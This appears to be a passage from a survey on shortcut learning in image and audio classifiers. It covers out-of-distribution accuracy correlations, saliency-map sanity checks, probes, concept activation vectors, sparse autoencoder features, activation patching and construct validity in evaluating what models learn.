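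A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also do well on new data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well on X-rays from any hospital, yet miss the condition in new emergency patients who haven't had a tube inserted. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it to pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

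A useful test needs enough cases where relying on the suspected cue gives the wrong answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when such cases are scarce. In all but one of its datasets, each minority group had only two examples. The corrected models did much better on the validation data used to choose among them than on the final test. A model guessing between two classes has a one in four chance of getting both examples right, so trying many versions will produce some that look corrected.

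### When old and new accuracy rise together

The models that do best on familiar data usually also do best on new data. If models became more accurate mainly by learning shortcuts, one might expect the opposite. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The points often lay close to a straight line, although accuracy was usually lower on the new data.

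Across 219 models tested on ImageNet and on a new test set collected in nearly the same way, a line relating the two sets of scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.996). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Training a model for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, usually moved it along the line instead of above it.

The relationship was weaker for wildlife photographs. A camera trap photographs passing animals from a fixed position, so its pictures all have much the same background, and a model can learn to associate that background with a species common there. On photographs from new traps, R² was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for the others. There was hardly any relationship for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which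 is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one.

Models can improve on both old and new test pictures by learning a shortcut, so a rising line on a plot of new scores against old ones doesn't show that they avoid shortcuts. Suppose the task is to tell two kinds of animal apart, and a background cue matches the label in 90% of the old pictures and 70% of the new ones. A model that guesses scores 50% on both sets. If it learns only the cue, its scores rise to 90% and 70%, though it has learned nothing about the animals. Its score on the new pictures would fall below 50% only if the cue matched the label less than half the time.

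*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the leading benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on spurious cues, because the change in their data doesn't make those cues harmful. These benchmarks can still measure how accurate a model will be on similar new data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful cues in existing test sets. They trained up to 4,200 models for each dataset, then used an optimisation program to select new pictures on which the models with higher accuracy on old data did worse. They checked each selection with models not used to make it.

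One dataset was Terra Incognita, a camera-trap collection that Beery, Van Horn and Perona introduced in 2018. The models were trained on pictures from three locations and tested on a fourth. Across all the pictures from the fourth location, the models' accuracy there correlated at 0.89 with their accuracy at the training locations. For a selection of up to 1,000 of those pictures (16%), the correlation was −0.77. The selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 for a selection of 77% of the pictures.

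When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. Those correlations are good evidence that something that helps on the old data hurts performance on part of the new data. They don't show what that something is, and it may not always be a shortcut. For example, if the new hospital labelled borderline X-rays differently, the models that had best learned the old hospitals' standard would disagree with the new labels most often.

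Errors in the training labels can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them all, higher accuracy on the old data went with lower accuracy on new data where colour predicted the label less reliably. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the models fitted the wrong ones, accuracy on the old and new data rose together.

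Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. On the selected pictures, models that were more accurate on the old set still tended to be more accurate on the new one, with correlations of at least 0.62. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Many of the datasets are public, so the models may have trained on both the old and the new pictures. If they trained on neither, both sets are new to them.

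## What interpretability methods can show about concept use

A drop in accuracy on new data can suggest that a classifier uses a shortcut, but may not show which one. Researchers use interpretability methods to examine how a network arrives at an answer and find out what it responds to. These methods are often good for finding a cue to investigate, but an experimenter usually still has to change something and see whether the answer changes to establish that the network depends on that cue.

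### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Methods differ in how they measure this contribution. The simplest uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides the score *f*(x) among the input values, so that their shares *R* add up to the score.

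The two approaches can give different results for the same classifier. For the two-feature classifier from the section on training, the gradients are the weights, 0.3 for the surface feature and 0.1 for the concept, so the surface feature looks three times as important as the concept. Measured by share of the score, which is 0.9 for the surface feature and 0.1 for the concept, it looks nine times as important.

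*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were accurate on horses. For some horse pictures, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

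The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The map had identified the tag as something to test, and these edits showed that the older classifier depended on it.

Most horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for these by grouping similar maps and inspecting each group. The groups corresponded to a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles. The same procedure revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through its maps one by one. The network accepts only square pictures, so software had padded the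 edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

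Maps based on the plain gradient changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which combines the internal maps of a late layer according to their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no information about the network or its training.

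After randomisation, maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed a bird's outline, because the outline came from the input. The pattern of positive and negative contributions, however, no longer matched the original. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have taken them for a good explanation, even though the randomised network had learned nothing.

In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

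*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives good reason to distrust a map that stays much the same when the network is randomised, but the test's result depends partly on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

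The best method also depends on the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings based on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. On most networks, Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored highest on a test of whether a map pointed inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter test using the object's exact outline showed that most of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. Both tests also assume that the network uses the object, so an accurate map of the classifier that relied on the source tag would fail them.

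### Looking for a shortcut nobody knows about

Lapuschkin and colleagues found their tag without knowing about it in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliably people can do this. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, and some of the resulting networks relied on the added cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes changed the network's classification to the cue's class for more than 85% of them. In the normal networks they used for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

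The table gives the similarity between a network's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. All the test pictures contained the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
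| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much for networks that didn't rely on it as for networks that did, and on the dog pictures the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more for the networks that didn't. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

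The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. With no explanation, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation it was 3, so the explanations lowered people's confidence but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned people about possible spurious cues, only those using concept activation vectors, described below, gave the defective classifier a median of 2.

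*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But a heatmap of a test picture can't highlight something the picture doesn't contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows using pictures with a planted patch, and the network often mislabelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason when applied to one of these sheep pictures. A method that traced the error back to the training pictures highlighted the patch, and did so more strongly when more of those pictures contained it.

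### Probes

The probes in earlier sections were small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. A typical probe has the form

*p* = softmax(*W***h** + *b*)

where **h** is the activity at one layer, training sets *W* and *b*, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds, as with much of the shape information in texture-biased networks. Suppose one internal number, *h*₁, measures traffic hum, another, *h*₂, measures barking, and the network's score for "dog" is 1 × *h*₁ + 0 × *h*₂. A probe with weights of 0 and 1 detects barking perfectly, but *h*₂ has no effect on the score. Such information can be left over from earlier training on another task, or may have survived because nothing removed it.

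*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether probes can identify a grammatical property of sentences, such as tense, in models that don't need it for their task. The researchers trained some models on tasks that required the property and others on tasks that didn't, and probes identified it about equally well in both. For speech, the probes in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) identified speakers from the activity of wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. The two probes had different tasks, so these figures don't show that the speaker matters more than the sounds to what the network does.

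*Direct or Mediated?* (2026) trained probes on three audio language models that answer questions about audio clips joined together. At the best layers, the probes identified spoken commands with 80.5% to 86.8% accuracy. Relevant information remained in the models' activity even when their answers were incorrect, so a wrong answer about a sound is poor evidence that the model failed to detect it.

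An extreme form of probing tries to rebuild the whole input. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained a music generator to reconstruct five-second clips from embeddings, the lists of numbers that audio models produce for later use. They then searched 26,367 clips for the ones most similar to each reconstruction.

| Audio model | What it learned to do | Original ranked first | Original in top ten |
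|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | label sounds | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| CLAP, one embedding per clip | match sounds with captions | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | label sounds | 9.4% | 20.1% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | label sounds | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| EnCodec | reconstruct sounds | 89.4% | 91.3% |

Guessing would rank the original first in 0.004% of cases, so even VGGish kept some detail specific to the recording. ConvNeXt kept far more. Labeling a sound "guitar" doesn't require identifying the exact recording, so much of what a classifier's activity contains may be irrelevant to its label. A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the generator may have been unable to use it.

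### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient to get closer to what a network uses. To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected pictures of striped things and random other pictures.
2. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's activity at one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, form the concept activation vector (CAV) **v**, a direction that stands for "striped".
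3. For each zebra picture, they calculated how much the "zebra" score would change if the activity moved slightly in that direction.
4. They counted the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

If *h* is the function that turns the layer's activity *f*(x) into the score for "zebra", the sensitivity in step 3 is

*S*(x) = ∇*h*(*f*(x)) · **v**

and the share in step 4 is called the TCAV score. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebras, the score is 0.8. The size of *S* makes no difference, so a concept that raises the "zebra" score by a minute amount in every picture gets a perfect 1.

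Even a random set of pictures produces some direction. To guard against meaningless directions, the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in step 1, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras at one layer.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" tested TCAV, its method for measuring how much a concept influences a network's predictions, in a case where the right answer was approximately known. Networks were trained on pictures with captions such as "cab" written on them, and the share of captions that matched the picture varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how far it relied on the caption. TCAV scores closely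 followed these results. When 50 people judged from attribution maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The direction can still be wrong. Suppose that a layer has two numbers, that a concept raises only the first, and that background noise adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and best detects the concept, so the classifier's weights point in the direction (1, −1). If the network's score rises with the second number and doesn't depend on the first, the concept has no effect on the score. But moving along (1, −1) lowers the second number, so *S* is negative and the concept seems to matter. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrated this problem with simulated data and recovered the true direction by measuring how the activity changes with the concept.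 *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes other problems, including directions that give conflicting results at different layers or mix associated concepts.

Researchers can also use CAVs to test only the concepts they have thought of. In the experiments with planted cues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and stripes when researchers supplied examples of them, but the scores for ordinary medical concepts showed no sign of a problem.

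### Singers and genres in music embeddings

Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, used CAVs to test whether music models associate genres with the singer's gender or language. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings from four models to detect concepts such as female vocals. They balanced the training examples within each genre so that the classifiers couldn't use genre as a shortcut.

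These models don't output a genre, so there was no "hip-hop" score whose gradient the researchers could calculate. They used a different score, the share of a genre's clips that fall on the "female" side of the classifier's boundary:

score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[**v** · x + *b* > 0]

In this formula, x is a clip's embedding, *b* is a constant, *N* is the number of clips, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For MERT, a model trained on music, the score was well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop and above 0.5 for soul and R&B. The pattern was stronger in MuQ-MuLan, which was trained on music paired with text, than in the related model MuQ, which was trained on audio alone.

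Because the test sets were balanced, this score measures whether the classifier errs more often towards one class than the other. Suppose half of 100 metal clips have female singers. A perfect classifier labels 50 clips as female and scores 0.5. If it misses 15 of the women and mistakes five of the men for women, it labels 40 as female and scores 0.4. The classifier for Portuguese was almost perfect on embeddings from Whisper, a speech recogniser, so its scores for most genres were almost certain to be near 0.5.

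The low score for metal is good evidence that the embeddings mix the sound of metal with the sound of male voices, but it doesn't show that a genre classifier built on them would use the singer's voice. A further experiment by Gebhardt and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They trained a hip-hop classifier on MuQ-MuLan's embeddings with equal numbers of male and female singers, and men still dominated the top half of its ranking. Adding some of the "female vocals" direction to the classifier's weights steadily reduced the men's share.

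### Naming units and sparse features

Instead of starting with a concept, researchers can start with a part of the network and try to name it. Single units are often hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these. It turns a list of activity values **z** into a much longer list **s**, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds **z** from it. A common version minimises

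‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + λ‖**s**‖₁

where **ẑ** is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries in **s**, which are called features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The usual way to name a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most. This can mislead because those inputs may be unusual. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 clips, and someone names it "barking" because the 20 that activate it most are all of barking dogs. If 8,000 of the other clips contain slamming doors and similar abrupt noises instead, the name is wrong for most of the clips. A fairer test is to draw clips from every level of activation, including zero, and ask someone who knows only the name to predict which ones activate the feature.

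Using text to name features can also mislead. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from models that match music with text. Each autoencoder turned 512 numbers into 4,096 features, of which between 5 and 100 were active on average. A common method assigns a word such as "violin" to the feature whose direction is closest to the word's own embedding. For about 300 musical terms, they found that several features usually stood out and seldom just one.

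The features closest to a word were also often inactive in music that fitted the word. A small classifier using only those features detected the concept hardly better than chance, with an AUC of about 50%. The researchers then searched for a small set of features that together rebuild the word's embedding while staying close to the embeddings of real music. With these features, the AUC was about 65% to 80%. The concept was therefore present but spread over several features, so naming features one at a time did not reveal it.

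Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, found groups of this kind by transposing music. Raising a C major chord by a semitone gives C sharp major, and 12 such steps lead back to C major. They trained three sparse autoencoders together on the same music at three pitches to work out which feature replaces which when the pitch rises. In two music models, they found rings of 12 features for major chords and for minor chords, and no single feature in the major-chord ring stands for "major chord".

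Songs in several keys suggested that another ring tracks the chord built on the fourth note of the major scale. In B flat major that chord is E flat, and in a song in that key, one of the ring's features was active during E flat chords but no others. From that song alone, the feature could easily have been misnamed "E flat chord".

Features can also correspond to simple properties of sound. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the sparse features of models that compress audio. The probes identified pitch, divided into 66 steps, with 75% to 87% accuracy, but brightness of tone, divided into 20 steps, with only 17% to 46%. When the researchers pushed the features towards a particular pitch and decoded the result, the pitch of the sound changed and its other properties mostly stayed the same. This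 is better evidence for a feature's name than a list of examples, because changing the features produced the expected change in sound. But these models generate or compress sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier would base its labels on such features.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model that identifies bird species, one part of the network scores concepts such as "webbed feet" and "long beak". A second part, often a simple weighted sum, predicts the species from those scores alone. This design is meant to guarantee that the label depends on the concepts, but it requires training examples labelled with concepts, which Gebhardt and colleagues point out can be expensive.

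The guarantee can fail because a concept score is a number and can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose two species have webbed feet, but one usually appears on water and the other on land. The true answer to "webbed feet?" is yes for both, so it can't distinguish them. But if both parts of the network train together, the first part can learn to output 0.95 for birds on water and 0.85 for birds on land. Both scores count as a correct "yes". The second part can then separate the species by whether the score is above 0.9, so the model uses the background to identify the species through a score labelled "webbed feet".

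Training does little to prevent this. The logarithmic loss described at the start is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.16 for a score of 0.85, a small increase compared with the benefit of getting the species right every time. The concept scores would still be 100% accurate in an audit.

Developers can detect the leak by rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 before the second part receives them. In this example, accuracy on the two species would fall to 50%. They can also train the concept scores first and fix them, so that the label can't influence them. Training then no longer rewards hiding extra information in the scores, though some may still pass through by accident, because the scores for feet may be closer to 0 or 1 when the network detects water. Rounding doesn't help if the concept score itself relies on a shortcut, as when a network answers "webbed feet" whenever there is water in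 the picture.

### Finding shortcuts by captioning sounds

Inspecting hundreds of attribution maps takes a long time, and for audio someone has to listen to each highlighted segment. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, by Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, describes a way to automate the listening:

1. Software divides each clip into segments of a tenth of a second and silences different combinations of them. A simple model then estimates which segments affect the classifier's answer most.
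2. It keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest.
3. Six audio language models each describe what remains.
4. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips from one class and lists up to five sounds that recur there and not in other classes.
5. The software keeps a sound only if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

The researchers ran the test on the five datasets with misleading correlations described earlier. In each, one type of sound always occurred with an unrelated one, such as applause with laughter. They counted the classifier as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on clips without the unrelated sound. The table shows the average of the classifier's accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other classes.

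| Target and accompanying sound | Sound present | Sound absent | Relevant description found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | none |

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts clearly and described the fourth vaguely. It correctly found nothing for the clock, which the classifier hadn't learned to use. One of the six audio models did identify the wind, but the software discarded that result because too few of the others matched it.

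The researchers report that the method never named an accompanying sound that the classifier hadn't learned to use. But for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it also listed "explosion", which was misidentified applause, and "beep", which was probably music cut short. Someone who didn't know the right answer might spend time investigating both.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen segments. Laughter occurred in every applause clip in the misleading dataset and in none of the other classes, so it might have appeared on the list even if the software had chosen segments at random. The clock is the only check on this, and a clock may be harder to hear than a laugh. Captioning random segments of the same clips would show how much the first step contributes. Until someone does that, the list is best treated as sounds the classifier may use, to be tested by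 adding or removing them.

### Changing a network's internal activity

Researchers can test whether a classifier's answer depends on a sound by adding that sound to a recording. They can also change the activity inside the network to test whether the answer depends on a particular internal pattern, which a probe can't show. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its activity from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied activity affects the answer.

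*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with probes in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. Besides the patches of the picture, the network processes a "classification token", a running summary from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang took a picture of two shapes, made a copy with one shape erased, and swapped the network's activity between its runs on the two pictures at each of the 12 layers.

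| Activity and layers | Can a probe identify the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Patch with a shape, last layers | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Classification token, middle layers | yes, about 90% accuracy | no |
| Classification token, last layers | yes | yes |

In the first row, the researchers took the activity for a shape that was present in both pictures and copied it from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture. This changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could barely identify the count from that activity. The probe had missed information that the network used. In the last layers, the patches contained information that probes could find but that had no effect on the answer. Tests on 20 pairs of pictures gave the same general pattern.

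A lack of effect is weaker evidence than an effect. In the last layers, patches all over the picture, including the background, contained the count, so changing one might do nothing because the others still carry the information. In the middle layers, later processing may overwrite what the researchers put into the classification token. To show that the network doesn't use some information, researchers would have to change every copy of it at once.

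Interventions also need controls, because any large disturbance can change an answer. Suppose that removing a "barking" direction from a sound classifier's activity lowers its accuracy on dogs from 95% to 70%. If removing a random direction of the same strength lowers it to 71%, the result isn't evidence that the classifier uses barking. If the random direction leaves accuracy at 94%, and removing "barking" hardly affects the labels for cats, the effect is specific. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used 22 random directions as a baseline for a direction derived from a model's image and text embeddings. A probe using only that direction was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where changing the activity along the direction also had the largest effect. But the probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers, so probing alone couldn't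 have shown that layer 5 was the important one.

A natural control for patching is to copy activity between two inputs with the same answer, which should not change the answer. Sparse autoencoders need another control, because they rebuild activity imperfectly and the errors alone may alter the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recommends checking that the rebuilt activity preserves the signal being studied before testing individual features. Strong interventions can also push activity outside the range that real inputs produce, where the network may behave differently. Paek and colleagues reduced this risk by rescaling the features after each change.

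Even a well-controlled intervention doesn't show that researchers have correctly named what they changed. A direction fitted to recordings of laughter may also represent the sound of a large room, and removing the direction would remove both. To test the name, researchers can add laughter alone to a recording and check that the network's activity moves along the direction and that the answer changes to "applause". They can then cancel that movement inside the network. If the answer changes back, the laughter affected it through that direction. If adding the echo of a large room instead has the same effects, "laughter" is too narrow a name.

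## When a human label describes what a model does

A name like "laughter" can be too narrow for what a network's internal activity represents, and a label like "angry" can also be wrong for what a whole classifier does. Saying that a model detects anger is a much bigger claim than saying that its answers matched 80% of the anger labels in a dataset. Psychologists similarly distinguish a score on an intelligence test from intelligence itself. They use "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score.

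### Construct validity

A construct is the property a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating the score as a measure of that property. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, give the example of blood pressure. A doctor can press on a vein from outside and note the pressure at which the blood stops flowing, instead of putting a gauge inside it. The physics of liquids explains why the outside pressure is a good measure of the inside one. No comparable theory connects matching a dataset's labels with recognising anger, so that connection needs separate evidence.

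*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, lists several kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that a score correlates with related measures. For example, an anger score should correlate with listeners' ratings of anger. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not simply track something else.

Suppose a classifier labels every loud clip "angry". A test has 100 angry clips, 90 of them loud, and 100 calm clips, 10 of them loud. The classifier is 90% accurate and agrees well with listeners. Somebody then adds 100 happy clips, 90 of them shouted. The classifier labels those 90 "angry" too, so only 90 of its 190 "angry" clips (47%) are angry. The original test showed that the classifier's labels agree with listeners' judgments of anger (convergent evidence), but not that they distinguish anger from other loud emotions (discriminant evidence).

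In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide the reasoning from a test score to a practical decision into steps, each with its own conditions. The table applies four of them to an anger classifier.

| Step | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do as well on new clips from the same source | The test clips are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
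| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other collections | Scores stay similar across collections and ways of scoring |
| Conceptualisation | It will do as well at recognising anger in general | The task, the clips and the scoring reflect what recognising anger involves |
| Decision | A call centre should transfer callers it labels "angry" | Transfers help, the system treats groups fairly, and there are no harmful wider effects |

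A held-out test supports only the first step. Even the third step is about how often the classifier is right, so a claim about which cues it uses needs separate evidence.

### A ballroom experiment

Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple classifiers on the ballroom recordings that Sturm had used earlier, this time with eight dance labels. They then considered four kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question | Result |
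|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the difference in scores real? | The classifiers scored 66–72%, and guessing scored 12–16% |
| Internal | What caused the scores? | Slowing or speeding up the music lowered accuracy, so tempo contributed |
| Construct | Do the scores measure rhythm recognition? | No, because tempo also predicts the labels |
| External | Does the result hold elsewhere? | Accuracy was 62–68% on 3,484 recordings, gathered from the same website over a decade later |

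The classifiers did nearly as well on the later recordings, but the test still couldn't show that they recognised rhythm. They could have relied on tempo instead, because the website presumably still sold music at the tempos that dance competitions require.

Sturm and Flexer conclude that the standard experiment, training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest, shows only that a system "has learned something about this dataset". That is fair for the standard experiment, but changing the tempo supported the more specific conclusion that the classifiers depended on tempo.

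Whether a classifier should use tempo to label ballroom music depends on its purpose. A ballroom label can refer to a rhythm, a type of dance or the tempo range that competition rules allow. Someone choosing music for a competition needs the right tempo, while someone studying rhythm needs a classifier that doesn't rely on it. Sturm therefore asks developers to define a use case that specifies the music, the form of the recordings, the permitted labels and the criteria for success.

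### Inferring a missing concept from errors

Many researchers treat a shortcut as evidence that a model lacks the concept its label names. They reason that anyone who knew what a cat was wouldn't call one an elephant because it had an elephant's skin, so the network must have learned something else under the name "cat". Goodfellow and colleagues drew the same conclusion from adversarial examples.

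People who know what a cat is also make mistakes, especially when they see a picture briefly or in pieces. An error is evidence that a classifier lacks a concept only if having the concept would prevent that error, and critics seldom say which errors it would prevent. Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) describes critics who reserve the word "learning" for results the learner can prove from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can, but by that standard children never learn to walk or to recognise objects.

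Evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut refutes the claim that it agrees with people on cases where the cue misleads. How much more it refutes depends on the size of the effect. The imaginary hum detector scored 0% once the dogs and cats swapped places, so it did not detect barking at all. Sturm's ballroom network still labelled 66% of waltzes correctly at altered tempos, so it would go too far to say that it had learned nothing about waltzes.

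### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular situation (performance). The distinction comes from the study of language and child development. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, because they expect objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't expect this, because they have poor control of their hands.

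A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits**, such as a simulated retina that blurs fine detail.
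- **Give people the machine's limits**, such as a fixed list of answers. A network that labels an abstract pattern "crossword puzzle" may have had no way to answer "stripes".
- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture but suddenly fail when the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks seemed to lack this sharp drop until researchers chose the patches to suit the networks.

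The evidence for the second recommendation is mixed, because *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weaker agreement between people and networks than Firestone's own study did.

Firestone also applies the distinction to texture bias. Networks trained on stylised pictures came to prefer shape, so he argues that ordinary networks could have classified by shape but their training had never required it. This stretches the idea of competence, because retraining changes a network's weights, whereas the babies didn't need lessons before the puppet show. The retrained network shows that the design can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original network could already do so. Probes of ordinary networks are better evidence of hidden competence because they don't change the weights, and they did find information about shape that the networks' answers didn't reflect.

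His clearest example of a real deficit is judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. On one such task, people needed six examples, while the best convolutional network tested was still near chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so the test format can't explain the difference. Those networks date from 2018, and the result doesn't carry over to current models.

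### Real patterns and inflated human standards

Buckner defends neural networks with a different argument. He uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. For example, some researchers tested children while they sat on a familiar adult's lap, but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then treated the difference in scores as a difference in intelligence.

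People often demand that a classifier explain its answers, but people's explanations of their own choices aren't reliable either. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap the item a person chose for another. Most people readily explain why they chose the item they were given, often without noticing the swap. Buckner therefore separates explaining what caused a decision from justifying it as correct. A classifier could be right for reasons that mean nothing to people, and the reasons given in a sensible-sounding justification may have had no effect on the answer.

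Buckner also argues that a network's answer to an adversarial example may not be a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and people may miss these features only because their senses are less acute. Buckner compares this to Einstein seeing things in equations that others did not.
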